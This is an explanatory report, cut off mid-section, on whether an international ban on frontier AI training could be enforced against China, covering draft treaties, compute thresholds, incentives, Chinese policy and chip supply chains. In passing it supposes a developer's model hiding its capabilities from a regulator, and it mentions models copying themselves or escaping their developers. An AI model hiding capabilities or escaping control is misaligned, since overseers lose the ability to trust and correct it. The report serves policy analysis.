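# Could an International Ban on Frontier AI Development Be Enforced Against China?

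## What would be banned, and what is the objection about China?

An international ban on frontier AI development would be an agreement in which states forbid anyone on their territory to train AI systems above a set size. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that building one could end in human extinction. No such agreement exists, but several groups have published drafts. This report's main example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence.

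A common objection is that China would stay out of such an agreement, or join and cheat. Defenders reply that frontier AI depends on chips that China cannot easily make, so other states can count the chips and watch how their owners use them.

In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Any government that acts on these appeals has to decide what it would need from China.

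### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have trillions of them. To find good values for the weights, a developer starts with random ones, runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The chips repeat this over an enormous body of data in a first stage of training called pre-training. Developers then post-train the model, usually on a smaller scale, to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem. When a user types a question, the chips run the finished model to calculate an answer. This process, called inference, does not change the weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although a popular service can occupy a great many chips.

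Training a model takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for the speed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the total as a rough stand-in for what a model may be able to do, and the speed as a sign of what the hardware's owner could train.

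Chips differ, so an agreement also needs a common measure for hardware. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (nearly 10^15 FLOP/s). A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which often determine how much useful work a large cluster does. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this but think these factors are too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause. The MIRI draft keeps speed as its main measure and adds a separate limit on memory, so that nobody can assemble an unmonitored cluster from slow chips with a lot of memory.

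Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At a utilisation of 40%, 1,000 H100s with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s together. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A single H100 would take 79 years, so developers train on thousands of chips at once. They link the chips with fast connections because every chip must receive the results of the others before the next adjustment of the weights.

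The formula also shows that a FLOP limit does not correspond to a fixed number of chips. Someone with 100 H100s can do the same run in a little under ten months, if it goes undetected for that long.

### What the proposals forbid

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join over time. The two countries form its Executive Council, decide by consensus, and each hold a veto over the technical body that updates the definitions and coordinates monitoring. The draft's claims about enforcement therefore all apply to a ban that China helps found and run, rather than one imposed on it from outside.

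The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring; according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, inspectors from both countries would have to approve them on site. Post-training would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, which limits how far a developer could improve an old model. Existing models could stay in use. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 at 2025 prices, would have to house it in a monitored facility. Other articles would restrict research into more efficient training and provide for tracking, inspection and, as a last resort, sanctions and force.

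The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because a cluster too small to be monitored should also be too slow to break the ban. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the limit works against training a complete new model. It works less well against post-training. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, which a patient developer could tolerate, and would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. The draft also forbids owners from networking several small clusters to stay below the limit, but enforcing that rule requires detecting the network.

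A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They call their numbers best guesses. *Taking control*, a 2023 paper on extinction risk, had already recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which was then around the scale of ChatGPT.

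*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits. It would create an international agency with a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could approve a short-notice inspection over China's vote. The MIRI version of November 2025 has a council of two that decides by consensus, so as written, its rules would let either China or the United States block an inspection.

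Other proposals set the ceiling a thousand times higher. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, and would require reporting from 10^25. It would also limit how fast a model may run to 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft sets no comparable limit on running a model. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would channel all frontier development through a single international institution. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), that plan also sets its ceiling at 10^27 FLOP and would require licences from 10^25.

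Their comparison also attributes a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues. But the proposal itself leaves the level of the ban open and mentions 10^25 as an example of the thresholds regulators cite, above which a training run would attract closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may record what the group had in mind, but 10^25 is weaker evidence of a proposed ban than the other figures.

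| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring from | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | 29 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No fixed ceiling; 10^25 FLOP as an example | Not fixed | About 10 months, for 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79 years |
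| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 79 years |

The last column applies the formula above at 40% utilisation. Whether a ban could be enforced against China depends on the compute ceiling. A state would need about 100,000 H100s to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within ten months, but only about 100 to break one at 10^24 in the same time. A high ceiling is far easier to police, but it permits far more powerful systems.

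The gap between the two also shrinks with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a level that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research for this reason, and Aguirre accepts that he might have to lower his cap.

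### The objection comes in three forms

People who ask "what about China?" may have any of three worries in mind, and an answer to one may not address the others.

China may refuse to join. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post about regulation in general, gives a reason to expect this: "The Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence." (Recursive self-improvement means AI that develops better AI.) A government that does not believe in the danger has little reason to give up the technology. But the post does not conclude that China would reject a treaty, and it quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says of a treaty with sufficient enforcement that "this should be something that China will want to see as well". Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither China nor the United States was worried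 enough to agree to a halt.

China may also sign and then cheat. It could declare most of its chips, keep some back, and train a forbidden model in a building that inspectors do not know about. Scher and colleagues at MIRI name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to their agreement, along with states outside it. They expect Beijing and Washington to suspect each other of hiding chips, so they reject any scheme that relies on states to hand over their chips voluntarily.

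Other states may also refuse to stop because they expect China to refuse or cheat. Aguirre describes people responding to a proposed halt with "but if we're stopped, they are going to rush ahead". He adds that "they" means China to Americans, America to the Chinese, and both to Europeans or Indians. MIRI reports a similar objection from critics of its draft, that countries will not give up a lead only to see a less cautious rival overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

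This last worry applies even if China complies. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is hiding a data centre, the agreement may fail. MIRI describes how it could collapse if members learn of a forbidden project, are not certain that they can stop it, and still have computing hardware that they can use to join the race. Enforcement must therefore make cheating hard and let a suspicious rival see that it is hard, early enough to act.

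### The reply from chips

The standard reply starts with hardware because software is nearly impossible to control. A file can be copied for free and sent across a border in seconds, while an AI chip is a physical object that only a few factories can make. The argument has four premises.

1. Frontier AI needs many advanced chips.
2. China cannot make enough of them.
3. The states that can make them are therefore able to control the supply.
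4. Control of the supply makes large amounts of compute visible.

Current methods of developing AI require many chips, as the arithmetic above shows, but that could change. Efficiency improves steadily, with occasional jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold by itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who trained models across separate clusters with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them. A developer who can do that still needs just as many chips, but doesn't need them all in one place.

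China is weak in chip production because a few foreign companies dominate the supply chain. According to MIRI, American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and three firms from South Korea and the United States dominate the specialized memory that the chips need. China is trying to reproduce every step, and MIRI judges its progress slow. That judgment could become outdated, and the sections on Chinese manufacturing test it.

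The argument most often overreaches when it assumes that a narrow supply chain can be controlled. MIRI calls it "virtually impossible" for a country outside the coalition to make the most advanced AI chips, but only if the coalition includes China, the United States and their close allies. The claim is about a third country trying to build an AI industry while both great powers block it, so it does not show that the United States and its allies could do the same to China.

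How much each premise matters depends on whether China joins. If it does, inspectors monitor its chip factories like everyone else's, and their ability to track each chip matters more than how many chips the factories can make. If China refuses, nobody inspects those factories, and the reply to the objection depends almost entirely on how few chips China can make, buy or smuggle.

Controlling chip production makes future chips visible, but it doesn't help locate those already in use or in storage. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for hidden existing chips as a separate task from tracking new ones, and expect it to be the first to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Some critics of such searches argue that new production will soon far exceed the old stock. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of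 the world's total.

The debate often conflates being behind in compute with being stoppable. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, worth one to two years of progress. That ratio matters for who would win a race, but China's ability to break a ban depends on its absolute amount of compute. A ban sets a fixed limit, and a tenth of US compute may still be many times what China would need to exceed it.

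Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, with verification to assure each that the other is keeping to its decision. His proposal does not depend on stopping China. He observes that states that have left a dangerous technology alone have generally chosen to do so, and that the record of preventing a major power from developing something it strongly wants "isn't great".

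## Would China accept a ban and keep to it?

Whether China would accept a ban and keep to it depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is and on what they expect the United States to do. A government that fears superintelligence for its own reasons is far easier to hold to a ban than one that still wants it but has agreed to give it up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that a superintelligence built with today's knowledge would kill everyone, including its makers. Leaders who understood this would fear for their own lives, so they would have no reason to rush ahead and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to North Korea's rulers, who broke international law to get nuclear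 weapons but have never used them, because they know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

They concede that some state might be reckless enough to build the AI if its leader saw a 95% chance that it would bring its creator great wealth and power, and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone. But they think the real odds are nothing like this, and that people who predict cheating are imagining such a leader.

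The comparison with North Korea also weakens their case. North Korea understood the danger of nuclear war and built the bomb anyway, because a state can benefit from owning a bomb it never uses. An AI ban would forbid building the system in the first place. The comparison therefore holds only for leaders who already believe nobody could keep a finished superintelligence under control.

### A small game

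A simple game shows how much depends on the odds. Two states each choose whether to halt or to build. The payoffs to each state are illustrative, and only their proportions matter:

- Both halt: 0
- It wins the race: +10
- Its rival wins the race: −10
- Catastrophe: −1000

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if anyone builds. Suppose first that the rival halts. A state that also halts gets 0. If it cheats, and nobody stops it, it can expect

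10 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = 10 − 1010p

This is positive only if p is below about 1%. At p = 5% it is −40.5, so a leader with these payoffs would turn down the bet that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. But if the leader rates catastrophe at −100, the expected value of cheating at 5% is +4.5, and it stays positive until p reaches about 9%. A leader who sees a 5% risk expects to gain by cheating if he thinks extinction is less than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Most people would rate extinction as far worse than that, but a ruler who expects to lose his power or his life anyway may not.

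Now suppose the rival will build whatever the state does. If the state halts, it loses the race, and its expected payoff is −10 × (1 − p) − 1000p. If it races with an even chance of winning, the possible gains and losses from the race cancel out, which leaves −1000p. Racing is therefore better by 10 × (1 − p), however large the danger, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way.

That result assumes that a second racing state adds no risk. If two racing states pressure each other to neglect safety, halting alone can make sense. At p = 5%, halting alone becomes the better choice once a second racing state would add about one percentage point to the risk.

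In practice, neither government knows what the other will do. The last column of the table shows how suspicious a state must be of the other before racing is its better option, using the −1000 payoff and an even chance of winning.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Value of cheating if the rival halts | The same, with catastrophe at −100 | Racing is better if the chance that the rival builds is above |
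|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +5.0 | +9.5 | 0% (always better) |
| 2% | −10.2 | +7.8 | 51% |
| 5% | −40.5 | +4.5 | 81% |
| 20% | −192 | −12 | 96% |

If catastrophe has a payoff of −1000 and its probability is below 1%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would be better off if both halted. A treaty between such states would depend entirely on enforcement. Above 1%, it is an assurance game, in which each state wants to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. Inspections that reassure each state that the other has halted can then be enough to keep both in the treaty.

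The game leaves out the fact that the proposed bans forbid much more than superintelligence. Developers have already trained many models above the MIRI draft's ceiling without causing a catastrophe. A government could accept everything that Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence and still consider one more secret run of that size safe and useful. If the run is worth +1 to the government, cheating is worthwhile whenever it estimates the risk of catastrophe at less than about 0.1%. Fear of superintelligence may therefore deter a state from building it but not from exceeding the ban's limit.

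### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

For several years, Chinese leaders have spoken about losing control of AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. The next month China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks, and a Chinese standards body included loss of human control in its national framework of AI risks. When he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi again called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

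This record fits poorly with the claim in Astral Codex Ten, quoted earlier, that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also named artificial superintelligence as the company's long-term goal. But official language is weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. "Human control" is also ambiguous, because a ruling party that censors public speech could use it to include stopping chatbots from giving citizens forbidden answers.

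No Chinese official appears to have endorsed a halt. The closest thing to a public test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI.

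Beijing's reply is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits, because the slowdown it rejected would have preserved an American lead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), alongside the slowdown Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the same month, the Los Angeles Times noted, China's minister of state security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

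In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Beijing has promoted the organisation further in 2026 and wants more cooperation under the United Nations, emphasising security, transparency and fair access for developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. Such a body could one day host negotiations about limits on AI, but its stated purpose is to spread the technology, while a ban would have to restrict who may own large numbers of chips.

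Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow binding rules on content. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are stricter than anything in US federal law, but they exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, and they set no limit on the size of a training run. China therefore has officials who are used to supervising AI companies, but their work under these rules focuses on what models tell users, and a ban would require them to look for models that have no users.

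The Chinese government's main aim is to get AI into use. Under the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council published in August 2025, it wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In principle this is compatible with the MIRI draft, which would let users such as factories and hospitals keep their existing models. But China would have to forgo later improvements and give foreign inspectors access to the data centres on which a growing part of its economy depends. Beijing may find the inspections harder to accept.

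Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in urging governments to be ready to halt development if models show worrying capabilities. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a co-author, has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. At a meeting in Beijing that year, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These positions, held by people with access to the government, are much closer to a ban. But their supporters would halt development only after a warning sign, while the MIRI draft would halt it for everyone before one appears.

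A state can support every safety measure that Chinese officials have named, such as testing, incident reports and human oversight, and still train larger models each year. Evidence that China takes AI risk seriously makes a later agreement more plausible, but it does not show that China would accept a halt.

### The dialogue with the United States

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

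The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name does not mean that the two sides are discussing a ban on superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese government's text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

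US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, described their purpose in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. A Chinese preview of the agenda appeared in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a post by a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster. It listed three possible topics:

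- a shared scale of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, such as a model that escapes its developers, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with a hearing for other states.

A limit on training is not among them. A ban would still need some of the same groundwork, since governments that cannot agree on what counts as a dangerous incident will struggle to agree on what counts as a breach. Even agreement on incidents was still far off. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

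The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue to begin") that the next session would be on 27 November. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the session as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether the session took place or what came of it.

Trump and Xi reportedly made one commitment that autumn, at the Shenzhen summit. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to allow no major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no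 specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Xi had made a narrower promise to Joe Biden in November 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises were easy to make, because neither country's military leaders want to let a computer decide when to launch its missiles, and neither promise came with inspections. They show that the two countries can agree on a principle about AI, but a ban would require both to give up something valuable and let foreigners verify that they had done so.

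### China's record on arms control

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, so it could join without giving up its weapons. It did have to stop helping other countries get them, and its early record on this was poor. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets for uranium centrifuges, for use at a site closed to international inspectors. After American protests, Beijing promised in 1996 to stop helping such sites, and its export controls have become much stricter since then.

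The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for an AI ban. It bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers, and inspectors visit both military sites and ordinary chemical plants. China ratified it in 1997, declared its former production facilities and has received international inspectors ever since. The United States has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's full compliance, because of Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents, but it has published no proof of a violation. An AI ban might depend on countries demanding surprise inspections of suspicious sites in other countries, a right that no member of the convention has ever used.

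China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. Its last announced nuclear test was in July of that year. American officials have since raised suspicions about very small explosions at China's test site, which Beijing denies. The United States has not ratified the treaty either, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. Even so, both countries have largely observed the ban for almost three decades.

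No treaty limits the size of China's nuclear arsenal, and it is growing fast. The US Department of Defense estimated the stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. China has refused to negotiate limits, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are several times larger. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the US to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Contacts have since improved. After a three-way meeting in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that touched on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

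China has tended to join agreements that bind everyone equally or don't restrict its own forces, and to refuse limits that would lock in an inferior position. It could see an AI ban as an equal limit or as one that locks in its inferiority. The ceiling on training would be the same for both countries, but the United States would enter the agreement with more chips and better models, and could continue to use them. China's negotiators would probably ask for something in return, such as a cap on the total number of chips that each side may run. Unrelated disputes, such as the one over arms sales to Taiwan, can also disrupt a treaty that both sides want.

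### Could Beijing hold its own companies to a ban?

A ban could also fail in China because a laboratory or a provincial government breaks it, even though the leadership in Beijing means to comply. *A Narrow Path* is a good test case for this because it depends heavily on national regulators, who could stop training runs and, in extreme cases, break up companies. The plan calls for these regulators to have adequate independence from political decision-making.

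A Chinese regulator cannot count on that independence. The Communist Party has authority over every agency, and AI companies have powerful allies in ministries and city governments. If the leadership regards a company as a national asset, its regulator has little power to object. A breach could begin with small favours, such as accepting an incomplete report on one training run, and then a test in which the developer has hidden what its model can do. After a few years the regulator may no longer know what the company is training.

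Local governments could also undermine a ban. Provincial officials build careers on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's clean air campaign from 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, switched off monitoring stations and delayed enforcement. The cheating declined when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A province that hosts a leading AI laboratory would have similar reasons to mislead inspectors.

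Companies can also look for gaps in the rules. A laboratory might train several models, each below the licensing threshold and partly on grey-market chips, then merge them into a more capable system. This could happen in any country, but Chinese technology companies compete fiercely on thin margins, and few have internal watchdogs that can stop a profitable project. In 2023 Google suspended the shopping app Pinduoduo after researchers found that some versions exploited security flaws in Android phones.

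China's civil nuclear industry suggests a way around some of these problems. Its regulators work inside ministries that the Party leads, so they are not independent in the Western sense, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese facilities alongside them. A treaty could likewise require competent regulators and joint inspections without requiring independence. It could rely on central inspection teams, as the clean-air campaign eventually did, and give foreign inspectors direct access. It could even use the Party committees inside technology companies, which report to the leadership through a separate channel. These measures would work only if the leadership wanted the ban to succeed, and a central government strong enough to discipline its provinces can also more easily hide a project of its own.

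The MIRI draft is more robust than *A Narrow Path* in one respect, because American inspectors would also have to approve a large training run, so a pliant local official could not approve one alone. But neither plan solves the problem that China will have less reason to honour an agreement once it no longer needs foreign chips and markets. A treaty must therefore offer it other reasons to stay, such as a share in the profits from AI systems that the members agree are safe.

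If an inspector finds an illegal computing cluster in a provincial Chinese data centre, the US government will have to decide whether China's central government ordered it. Wrongly blaming the central government could end the treaty over a crime that it would have punished.

### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

Chinese officials also have reason to expect the United States to cheat on a ban or refuse one outright. In September 2026, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. Two months later, VOA quoted him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, by which he means AI in general. But he told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Even on a generous reading,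 his government supports some safety rules but rejects a halt, which is roughly China's position too.

The game helps explain the American position. Suppose the United States believes it has an 80% chance of winning a race and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. It can expect about +1 from a race that both countries join and 0 from a mutual halt, so it would refuse the treaty. China, with a 20% chance of winning and the same estimate of the risk, can expect −11 from that race, so it would gain a good deal from a halt. If leaders think the risk is small, the country that is ahead is more likely to refuse. China would still have an incentive to cheat, because a state that is behind has the most to gain from secretly continuing while its rival stops.

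Beijing also sees the United States tightening its controls on chips while it talks about cooperation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in early December that Washington was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". In the same discussion, he demanded a "favorable balance of power" in the region, The Korea Times reported. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection in the Los Angeles Times by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to compute.

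American promises can also be short-lived. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which few controversial agreements get, and a president can abandon a less formal agreement at will. US policy could also move towards a ban. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Given how widely American politicians disagree, Chinese leaders may think the United States could sign a ban under one president and resume training under the next.

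Such doubts matter more if a government thinks defeat would be a disaster. In the table above, a state that saw a 5% risk of catastrophe and counted defeat as a loss of only 10 points would keep to the halt until it thought its rival was more than 81% likely to be building. If Chinese leaders expect an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule and count that as a loss of 500 points, the threshold falls to about 14%. The same applies to an American president who expects Chinese domination. Two governments that both prefer a halt could then abandon it over a suspicion that each thinks is probably false.

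## Why are frontier AI chips hard to make, and how far has China got?

If China refused a ban, a coalition of other countries would have to rely on its control over chips. That control is limited by how much China depends on foreign suppliers, which varies by manufacturing stage.

A company such as Nvidia designs the processor. A foundry builds it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and prints the circuit patterns with lithography machines bought from a specialist. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts it beside the processor.

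| Step | Leading firms | Main Chinese firms | China's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon | Immature software |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Aishengna (DUV), a secret state project (EUV) | Mirrors and light sources for EUV |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | No EUV machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | Low output and older technology |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Large packages without costly failures |

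### Design

An AI chip consists largely of identical arithmetic units and the circuits that feed them data. Nvidia designs these parts very well, but its software is even harder to copy. Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA system to write and tune code for the company's chips since 2007. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018.

CANN is still much harder to work with. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This weakness may not last, because export controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, and Huawei can fix the faults they find.

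Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, which many newer models use, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI attributes this gap partly to Nvidia's design, but also to the B300's larger area of silicon and denser transistors. Huawei can't match those last two advantages through better design, because they depend on what a foundry can make.

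### How fine a pattern can a machine print?

A lithography machine works like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. It projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto a wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. A chemical then washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material on them. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers, which together form the transistors and the wires between them.

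The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

CD = k1 × wavelength / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line in a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. k1 covers everything else engineers can improve, such as the coating and the shape of the mask that carries the pattern. For a dense pattern in one exposure, k1 can't fall below 0.25, and a good factory gets it to a little under 0.3.

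The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They also keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises the NA to 1.35. An ordinary EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm. With k1 at 0.29:

- immersion DUV: 0.29 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 41 nm
- EUV: 0.29 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

ASML's newest EUV machines, which it calls High-NA, have an NA of 0.55 and could reach about 7 nm.

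Chipmakers usually quote the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, which is twice the CD. One exposure therefore gives a pitch of about 80 nm with immersion DUV and 24 nm with EUV. Neither figure matches the name of a process node, and a "7 nm" chip contains no wires 7 nm apart.

### Printing the same layer several times

China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC, its leading foundry, gets past the 80 nm limit by printing a layer in several passes. It can split the lines between two masks, print and etch every second line, and then print the others in the gaps. This halves the pitch if the second pattern lands within a few nanometres of the right place.

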